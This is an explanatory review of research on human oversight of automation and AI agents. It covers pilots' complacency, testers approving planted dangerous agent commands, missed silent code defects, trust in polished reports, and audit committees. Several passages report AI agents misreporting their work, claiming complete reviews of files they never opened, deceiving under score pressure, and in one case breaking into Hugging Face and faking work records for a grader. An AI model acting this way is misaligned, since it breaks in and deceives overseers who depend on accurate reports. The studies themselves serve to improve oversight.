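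The flight simulation shows how this could happen. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half of them. With the more reliable automation, she would make 30 glances in ten minutes and catch one of the two faults the automation missed. Glancing every ten seconds would catch both, but she would need 30 more glances to catch that one extra fault. If the target drifts a little each time she looks away, the extra glances may not be worth it.

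In the 1992 experiment, the groups didn't differ significantly in how well they steered or managed the fuel. The people whose machine changed in reliability caught many more faults, apparently without doing worse at these other tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the group with constant reliability was saving its attention for something more useful. With 24 people, though, a small difference in steering or fuel management could have gone undetected.

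*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* took the objection further. In its model of the flight task, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. If a good record had been making them complacent, their monitoring should have become worse as the record grew. The paper concludes that complacency doesn't explain their poor performance. That conclusion depends on how the model weighs attention against missed faults, and someone who thinks missed faults are worse than the model assumes could reach a different one.

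To answer the objection, a study has to measure where people look, because a detection rate can't distinguish someone who never looked at a gauge from someone who looked and missed the problem. It also has to set how much a missed fault counts relative to a spell of bad steering, and preferably tell participants. Participants in the 1992 report were told to focus on the other tasks and also to catch every failure, so they had to guess how much each mattered relative to the other. Researchers can then work out how much people should have looked at the gauges, and whether they fell below that level as the machine's good record grew longer.

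Later studies have supplied the first measurement. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable while researchers tracked their eyes. People spread their attention about equally across the displays, and their detection of failures hardly depended on reliability. They did detect fewer failures when the workload was high, as the attentional account predicts. They seem neither to have neglected the 95% display, as they should have if a good record led them to check less, nor to have favoured the 70% display, as one would expect if they were allocating attention efficiently. Perhaps they hadn't worked out which displays were more reliable, or found it easier to look at all three in turn than to keep track of reliability.

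In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tested conditions closer to those that worry overseers. Seventy-three people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation failed only twice. It missed one target, which 34% of participants noticed, and raised one false alarm, which 67% noticed. Those who detected the failures looked at the central sensor feed for longer and returned to it more often. But the study had no comparison group using less reliable automation, so we can't attribute the low detection rate to the automation's good record.

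Their study also found that trust fell among people who noticed the failures and rose among those who didn't. To someone who missed both failures, the machine appeared to have run for 40 minutes without a mistake. Missing a fault can therefore make the machine seem more reliable and give people a reason to skip the next check.

*Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) found that drivers with higher trust in an automated car looked longer and more often at the displays inside it, especially a tablet, and suggests that very high trust may reduce attention to the displays that matter for monitoring. This supports the second link in the chain from good reports to missed faults, that trust makes people check less. But a driver who looks at a tablet while the car steers well may be making sensible use of her time. These eye-tracking studies compare gaze with reliability, detection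 or trust, and those comparisons don't establish how much looking the task warranted. The objection to calling people complacent therefore still stands, but it doesn't challenge the finding that they often miss a reliable machine's rare failures.

### From gauges to reports

An evaluator with forty reports to read is in a similar position to the participant with a joystick and two other jobs. Some of her work has a deadline and someone who will complain if it is late, but nobody complains if she doesn't open the logs. Competing tasks therefore probably matter for checking reports as they do for monitoring gauges. Undetected faults probably affect trust in the same way too, since a false report she never checks looks the same to her as a true one. Bainbridge's logbook resembles a form on which a reviewer ticks every box without taking in what the report says.

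Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a developing failure, by compensating for it, until it is too late to control. A company's monthly summary could hide a failure in a similar way without anyone intending to deceive. If engineers patch each failure of a filter before the end of the month, the summary may show a steady success rate while the filter needs more and more patches.

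The evaluator has longer to catch a problem than the participants did. A fault in the simulation disappeared after ten seconds, so a participant who was looking elsewhere missed it. Logs usually last, so the evaluator can read April's in September and recover much of what she missed in one thorough review. She has to decide, perhaps once a month, to look at something other than the report, which doesn't require the kind of unbroken attention that fades within half an hour. We can learn little about that decision from the experiments, because their participants had the evidence on the same screen.

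Unlike a gauge, a company can also have an interest in what the people watching it believe, and it can adjust its faults to the times when they look away. Its reports contain explanations as well as readings, and a reader may accept a bad figure because the explanation beside it is good. The closest comparison in recent work is with people who review an AI agent's code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that these reviewers were often highly confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign of failure.

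## How well do people supervise AI agents that usually get it right?

The automation in the flight simulation missed at least two faults every ten minutes, whereas a coding agent can propose a hundred harmless commands before a dangerous one. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which an agent repeatedly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

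Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so their review would have added little to the classifier's.

### How far to trust the experiment

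Anthropic published both this result and its approval rates to support making the classifier the default in Claude Code from 14 August. The announcement describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so it is hard to judge how easily a tester should have spotted them. The experiment also compared the classifier with typical reviewers rather than careful ones. In an earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

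The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code in it. A tester might have read a command to delete everything and reasoned, correctly, that nothing valuable would be lost. If many testers reasoned this way, 13.6% is too low an estimate for people working on their own projects. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Their expertise is also unclear, since the announcement's text calls them professional testers, while a chart from Anthropic calls them paid developers.

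Some evidence from real work points the same way. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose how to supervise the agent, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

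The decline from 17% to 5% could reflect growing trust in the agent, fatigue, or both, because each harmless request improves the agent's record and requires another click. The testers who answered 50 requests before the planted one may also have been the fastest clickers. To separate trust from fatigue, an experiment could give some testers a rest after 50 requests and switch others to an unfamiliar agent. A rest should help only if testers were tired, and a new agent should help only if they had come to trust the old one.

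Whatever caused the decline accounts for only a small part of the result. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when the agent had almost no record and testers had little reason to be tired. The record built up during the session can explain at most the later rise in approvals of 12 percentage points. Testers may have already trusted coding agents when they arrived, or they may never have been in the habit of reading such requests.

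### Rare and common dangers

People catch much more when harmful requests are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who don't work in software. One group of 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, and blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. They also seem to have read the requests, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They may have noticed some of the overreach and approved it because they welcomed the extra help.

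A browser game gives a similar figure. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, after a warning that some are threats (about 34% are). Over 40,000 plays, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats. While 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so without blocking more than one safe command in five. The author describes it as a game, not an academic study, and its players chose to take part.

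These results differ from Anthropic's in the people, the tasks and the warnings, so the gap between roughly 60% and 13.6% can't be put down to rarity alone. But the gap resembles the result of the vigilance experiment, in which people missed far more targets when a block contained only two. This is a problem for oversight because faults are rare in an agent that usually gets it right.

Users may still be safer with the better agent. Suppose an agent proposes 50 dangerous commands in every 1,000 and its user catches 60% of them, so 20 get through. If a better agent proposes one in every 1,000 and its user catches only 5% of such commands, slightly less than one gets through on average. But the user's supervision now contributes almost nothing, and she can't count on noticing a command that would destroy a company's data.

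### What approval rates measure

Users' 97% approval rate for permission requests doesn't show how vigilant they are. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. A user who rejects 3% because she wanted something done differently could still approve every dangerous one. Researchers can distinguish between these users by seeding faults, such as the planted commands.

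The 97% also excludes requests that users have chosen not to be shown. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Users may reject plans far more often (39% of the time) because they know what they want built but have no opinion about which command the agent should run next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

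A survey of 203 developers supports this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked the developers why they intervened while an agent was working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command.

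Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among other developers. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more quickly, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They treat these approvals as habits rather than mistakes, since a familiar, low-risk action may not need a close look.

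Sometimes a close look at the request isn't enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Players of the browser game missed this kind of threat most often. They approved the command 65% of the time, although the agent's log, just above the request, showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

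### Faults in finished code

Approving a command takes a second or two, but judging a finished piece of code can take ten minutes. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this slower kind of checking in October 2026. Their 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed two rounds of three short tasks with a coding agent. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, contained a silent defect on another and failed visibly on the third.

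The code had to pass automated checks before a participant could finish a task. Both the correct code and the code with a silent defect passed, while the visibly faulty code failed with a comment that explained the problem. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, for example, the agent had to total a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total wasn't zero.

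Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they resolved one. The time they spent differed more between the two outcomes, at 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 for missed ones, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

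Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required checks, for example by rerunning the code or asking the agent to review it. But they examined a risk that mattered for the task in only 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, they didn't recognise the problem despite having that evidence. Counting checks would therefore make these participants look much more vigilant than they were. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a related habit among developers, who skim an agent's output and use test results as a proxy for correct code.

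These misses aren't good evidence that a long record of success weakens checking, because the agent had no such record. Its first attempt was wrong on four of six tasks, although participants didn't learn about the silent defects until the end of each round. People can evidently miss most silent defects even without months of good experience with an agent.

The study contains two hints about earned trust. The first comes from interviews with 12 regular AI users before the main experiment, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Her remark directly describes trust reducing checks, but it is only one person's recollection of her own behaviour.

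The other hint is that people seemed to relax quickly after a failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The failure may have put them on guard, and a single success may have been enough to undo the effect.

But the 24 tasks came from only 12 people, and the 11 came from six. If those six had caught three more defects, their rate would have been 36%, close to the average for the whole study. The six also saw the kinds of output in the same order in both rounds, so their low rate could partly reflect who happened to be in that group. The defects varied in difficulty too. Participants caught one of them in 1 case out of 12 and another in 9 out of 12, though the difference between the groups remained after adjusting for this. Overall, however, participants caught about 40% of silent defects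 whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they chose their checks better and interpreted the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone received the feedback.

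### Reviewers who become more lenient

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, so they can't show what happens as someone gets used to agents over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code for public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

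Approval of code by human programmers in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Tiredness alone should have made reviewers more lenient about everyone's code, so this suggests that the rise in approval of agents' code has a cause specific to agents. It could be growing trust, a habit of approving agents' work with little scrutiny, or better code. Yu, Jia and colleagues favour habit under a growing workload, but they had no measure of the code's quality and can't rule out that it improved. Approval of agents' code rose more with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, which counts somewhat against better code as the whole explanation, although project teams may also have learned to give their agents better instructions.

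*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later analysis of the same reviewers, weakens the case for habit. It found no steady decline on four measures of how varied, specific and constructive the comments were. Reviewers commented less often, but when they did, they had about as much to say. Someone reviewing out of habit might write emptier comments, but might also write none, which an analysis of comments can't detect.

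### Do experienced users supervise better?

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals more often than less experienced users do, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user. This is the main evidence that fewer approvals needn't mean less supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses it to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The 13.6% result gives that argument some support, since a required approval does little if people give it without reading.

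Part of the rise in interruptions probably comes from the change in settings. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she has turned approvals off, she can stop it only by interrupting. A fair comparison would add refusals to interruptions for both groups, which the study doesn't do.

Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, the agent took about five actions per instruction when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. The expertise rating measures knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. But if experienced users' turns are longer in the same proportion, they interrupt less often per action, about once every 133 actions, down from once every 100.

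More interruptions may not mean better supervision. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, which is useful, but correcting an agent's approach is different from noticing that it is about to do something dangerous. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been supervising less, or the agent may have needed less correction.

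In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. But more than half of all the developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, so some may have shifted their attention from approvals to monitoring. Both findings rely on self-reports.

Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, because they knew where the defects were. Participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at resolving silent defects, but those who were better at Python resolved more of them. Advanced programmers resolved 57% and beginners 17%, although these groups contained only seven and six people. On this limited evidence, practice with agents changes how people supervise them, but being able to do the work oneself matters more for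 catching their mistakes.

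## What does a polished report do to the person who reads it?

An overseer may trust a report because earlier ones proved accurate, or because this one is clear, thorough and well sourced. The second reason applies even to the first report a company sends. Researchers measure the effect of presentation alone by showing people the same information in different forms, or by varying the form at random, and comparing how much people trust it.

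### The same answer in different forms

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI-generated answers to search queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccination. Adding reference links made people trust an answer more, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Colouring passages by how certain the AI was made people trust the answer less, even when some of the colour marked high certainty. A note about how the search system worked did not change trust on average.

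In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated its answers. Each participant was assigned to see no citations, one or five, and some were shown random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations had no more effect than one. Participants hovered over a citation to see its address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. When they hovered over random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Random citations therefore seem to have raised trust mainly among people who didn't look at them.

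Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that an AI's answer was correct. For 179 participants, they varied the length of the explanation and how sure the AI sounded. These participants were much more confident in an answer when the AI said "I am sure" than when it said "I am not sure", and more confident when the explanation was longer. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a bare statement such as "I am sure the answer is B" (guessing would give 50%). The models were old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), but the result is about how people judge answers, which has probably changed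 less than the models have.

The evidence on fluency is weaker. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers editing abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters on average in AI-written ones than in human-written ones. It suggests that less experienced researchers took fluency for quality. But the abstracts differed in more than fluency, and some of the AI-written ones may have needed less editing.

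These effects have limits. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly rejected an AI's confident judgments that someone was lying. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw either of two kinds of explanation were no more confident in their decisions than people who saw none.

Most of these experiments measured trust, not whether trust makes readers check less and miss faults. Li and Aral's results on checking are mixed. People who trusted an answer more spent less time evaluating it, which is consistent with trust reducing checking. But adding references raised trust and also made people click more and spend longer on the answer, while showing uncertainty lowered trust and made them spend less time. A feature that makes a report more convincing can apparently also give the reader more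 to examine.

### Why polish persuades

A reader who can't easily judge the work itself can still judge whether the report reads smoothly and seems complete. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style or its citations as signs of accuracy. This shortcut is reasonable as long as careful people write better reports than careless people do. If 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones send clear reports, a clear report quadruples the odds that a company is careful. If an AI tool then raises both figures to 95%, a clear report is no longer evidence either way.

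Something like this happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some workers a tool that wrote a cover letter for a specific job in one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than five million applications from before and after. The correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It fell for letters written without the tool too, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers had reason to discount the letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that before AI, workers who put in more effort wrote better-matched applications, but among those who used the site's tool, more effort went with a worse match.

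The employers on Freelancer.com instead gave more weight to workers' past records, and the correlation between reputation scores and being contacted rose by 22%. Overseers who learn to discount polish may likewise rely more on earned trust, with the problems that brings. They may also learn more slowly than the employers did. The correlation with cover letters fell most among experienced employers, who knew the applicants better, whereas an evaluator who doesn't open the logs may never find out that a polished report was false.

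### How accurate are AI agents' reports?

AI agents write fluently whether or not they have done the work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions up to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. That share rose over time, although episodes became less frequent overall. The rise was not statistically significant when code-editor and command-line sessions were tested separately, so part of it may reflect a shift to the command line, where misreporting accounts for a larger share of episodes.

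Developers can object only to false reports they notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by checking 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The paper also examined a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them. Of those claims, 69% overstated success.

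Many of these reports described real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the user's request was still unfinished. A reader who checked only the test results would have found nothing wrong.

How often agents falsely claim success depends heavily on the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer service by models from around the end of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. When the models failed an airline or retail task, they falsely claimed success nearly half the time. But they usually succeeded, so false claims of success occurred in only 616 of 9,876 tasks, or about 6%. A user who believed every claim of success would have been right more than nine times in ten, so an agent could earn trust despite misreporting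 so many of its failures.

Agents did worse on longer, duller work. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from mid-2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and describe how they had done it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the reader, either by claiming a complete review (53%) or by not mentioning the gap (28%). Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

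The false claims also concealed missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but at least their readers knew about the gap. The rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks, because the researchers made the reviews demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

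### Error, training and deception

An agent can give a false report without lying, because it may believe its code works after its own tests passed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that in 59% of coding agents' failures, the agent's own tests had passed. Models are also too sure of their own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave higher confidence to answers that researchers presented as the model's own than to answers they attributed to the user.

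An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is probably not making a mistake, since it can see the record of what it opened. Training may be a better explanation. Like any other reader, a person or model grading an agent's work may rate a confident summary above an honest account of unfinished work. Training would then make confident summaries more common, even if the agent had no plan to deceive. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the overclaiming in their own experiment.

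"Deception" is a better word when an agent recognises a failure but reports success because an honest report would leave it worse off. In *DecepEval* (2026), false reports were more common when instructions pressed the agent to report success. One agent had identified a defect but overstated its progress after being warned that an honest report would lower its score. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models under pressure and found that they differed widely in how often they deceived. Some invented success, and others left out limitations they knew about. Pressure isn't always necessary. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that when they couldn't do a task, all 11 agents it tested sometimes hid failures or fabricated results without being told to.

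The reader of a single false report usually can't tell whether the agent made an honest error or was trying to look successful. The difference matters when she decides what to do next, because better tests may prevent honest errors, but an agent trying to look successful can learn to pass them.

### Why admitting faults is persuasive

People have good reason to believe an admission, because the person who makes it usually has something to lose. Agents' admissions seem reliable too. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on their work with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

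Treating an admission as evidence for the rest of the report is riskier. In the earlier example, honest companies admit serious failures four times as often as concealers, so when the company reports its broken filter in February, the probability of concealment falls from 10% to 2.7%. That one admission lowers the probability about as much as four passed checks would, and brings it below the level at which the evaluator could stop checking.

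But a company that conceals problems could learn to admit a broken filter as often as an honest company does, particularly if it has already fixed the filter. The admission would then be no evidence of honesty. The evaluator should give the admission more weight if it hurt the company, for example by delaying a release. Regulators face a similar problem when firms disclose minor violations.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected its own factual error. Even then, some participants trusted it a little less than before the error. People changed their beliefs equally whether the correction came from the chatbot or an outside source. This is indirect evidence that credibility earned through self-correction could endanger oversight. A direct test would have the chatbot correct a small error and leave a large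 one unmentioned, then measure whether people become less likely to find the large one.

### Reports that a reader can check

Explanations can also make people less likely to accept errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on an AI's wrong answers and more on its right ones. People also took inconsistencies in an explanation as a sign that something was wrong. A company that uses AI to smooth out inconsistencies in a report may therefore remove a useful warning.

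This can be true even though invented references raise trust. Sources can reassure readers who only notice that they exist, and also help readers who open them and find relevant evidence. But even good evidence doesn't make people properly cautious. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using AI explanations or retrieved passages were still too confident when they got the answer wrong.

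Most features of a report can either help a reader check it or merely reassure her:

| Feature | Helps the reader check | Only reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and links | Lead to the evidence for a particular claim | Are numerous but irrelevant, or nobody opens them |
| Length | Lists what the writer examined and left out | Adds description that the reader can't verify |
| Stated confidence | Falls when an error is more likely | Stays high throughout |
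| Explanation | Includes a step that the reader can test | Sounds plausible to someone who can't judge it |
| Test results | Identify the version tested and the conditions | Show that some other version passed |
| Admitted faults | Show which conclusions are now uncertain | Concern small problems already fixed |

Stated confidence helps only if the writer can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording happened to match those probabilities, readers' estimates of whether an answer was right became more accurate. But readers did no better when they had to answer the questions themselves, probably because most of them didn't know the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with the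 right one.

Checking may also discourage false reports. In the customer-service tasks Advani studied, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of their failures in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks differed in other ways, so Advani doesn't treat this as proof that checking reduced false claims.

In the inspection game, cheaper checks lower the rate of violations. If a report linked each figure to the right log and cut the cost of a check from $1,000 to $100, the equilibrium violation rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, as long as the company couldn't doctor the logs. AI agents have already tampered with such evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite a case investigated by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The agents expected a grader to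 read the records of their work, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear signs of faked actions.

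## Do audit committees and auditors go easier on managers they trust?

People have checked company accounts for much longer than they have checked AI. A company's managers write its accounts and know more about the business than anyone who reviews the accounts. Internal auditors, who are employees, test whether the company's controls work. They usually report their findings to the audit committee, although a senior manager may set their budget. External auditors, who work for an outside firm, compare the accounts with records and other evidence, then publish an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

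The audit committee oversees both groups of auditors. In the United States, it hires the external auditor, sets the fee and handles disagreements between the auditor and the managers. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014), US rules allow only independent directors on the committee, meaning people who have never worked for the company or for a firm that does business with it. A typical committee has three or four members.

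Trust could weaken this arrangement in two places. An auditor who trusts the finance chief may accept an explanation without testing it. If the auditor does object, committee members who trust the finance chief may side against the auditor.

But people trust managers for different reasons. Some trust almost everyone, which psychologists call dispositional trust. Others trust a manager because they are friends. Earned trust comes from the manager's past reports and dealings, and most studies of audit committees don't measure it.

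### Trusting committee members

Rose, Rose and Dibben (2010) tested dispositional trust in an experiment, reported in *The effects of trust and management incentives on audit committee judgments*. When managers had a reason to manipulate earnings, more trusting committee members were less likely to support the external auditor. They apparently saw the same motive to cheat as other members, but they were less likely to doubt the managers' credibility or suspect deception, which accounted for the difference in support.

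Auditors make mistakes too, and a member who distrusts managers will probably support the auditor even then. The experiment also concerns a tendency that members bring to the job. Its results may help a board decide whom to appoint, but they don't show how several years of good reports affect current members.

Auditors show a similar pattern. In *Attention to Evidence of Aggressive Financial Reporting and Intentional Misstatement Judgments*, an experiment with 125 practising auditors, the less trusting ones paid more attention to evidence of aggressive reporting, which is accounting that stretches the rules in the company's favour. Those who paid more attention were more likely to believe that someone had misstated the accounts on purpose. Auditors also paid more attention when the experiment prompted them to be sceptical.

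### Friends of the chief executive

Researchers can study friendship by looking for social ties, without asking people whom they trust. In *The audit committee*, Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) looked for ties between chief executives and audit committee members at US-listed companies from 2004 to 2008. According to CPA Practice Advisor, almost 40% of about 2,000 companies had committees with such ties, and on those committees an average of nearly half the members had ties to the chief executive. Some pairs had worked together, served on the same board or attended the same university. Bruynseels and Cardinaels counted a tie as friendship if both people belonged to the same club, charity or leisure group.

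Companies whose committees had friendship ties seemed to get weaker oversight. Their accounts contained more non-cash items that depend on managers' judgement, which can be a sign of manipulation. They paid their external auditors less, which suggests the auditors did less work. The auditors were less likely to warn that the company might fail or to report weaknesses in its internal controls. Ties through work or education had no significant effect on their own.

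Each of these findings would be weak evidence alone. A company may get few warnings because it is healthy, and pay a low fee because its accounts are simple. But healthy companies with simple accounts shouldn't also show more signs of manipulation, so the findings are more convincing together.

Friendship may not be the cause, though. Bruynseels and Cardinaels suggest that chief executives who want to control financial reporting may appoint friends to the committee. If so, that desire for control would explain both the friendly committee and the questionable accounts. A better test would be to look at committees that get a new chief executive who happens to belong to the same club as some of the members. Because the new chief executive didn't choose those members, any decline in oversight would be easier to attribute to the friendship.

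Friends may also fail to object for reasons other than trust. A committee member can doubt a figure and keep quiet because he and the chief executive see each other at the golf club. Bruynseels and Cardinaels describe such members as "less likely to rock the boat", which would also apply to a friend who had doubts.

In *Audit Committee Oversight of Fraud Risk*, Wilbanks, Hermanson and Sharma came closer to measuring vigilance. They asked 134 members of US audit committees what they did to assess fraud risk and managers' integrity. Members with personal ties to the chief executive reported doing less of both. Members with professional ties to other independent directors reported doing more, as did those who had worked as corporate controllers, the managers who run a company's accounting. Because the members reported on themselves, some of the difference could be in how they describe their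 work.

Professional ties to the chief executive or finance chief made no detectable difference in this survey. Such ties are probably the closest either study comes to earned trust, because a director who has worked with a chief executive has seen how he behaves. Neither study found these ties harmful, which is mildly reassuring. But working with a chief executive may have taught some directors to trust him and others to watch him closely, and the two effects could cancel out. To study earned trust, researchers would need to know how accurate the chief executive's earlier reports to each director had been.

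### Weak oversight without trust

Committees can also oversee reporting just for show without trusting any particular manager. For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), Beasley and colleagues interviewed 42 members of US audit committees. Many said they tried to monitor reporting effectively and avoided committees that were only ceremonial. Yet the researchers found both real monitoring and ceremonial action in all six areas of committee work they covered. Answers differed notably between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those appointed before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US rules after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

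Expertise doesn't always help, which may be partly because experts trust themselves too much. In *When Expertise Isn't Enough*, Gladys Lee (2026) studied US-listed companies from 2004 to 2021 and counted the complaints of financial misconduct that employees took to a federal agency after first raising them inside the company. A high number suggests that the audit committee handled the internal complaints badly. Companies with more financial experts on the committee had fewer outside complaints when committee members received little of their pay in shares, but more complaints when members received a lot of it in shares.

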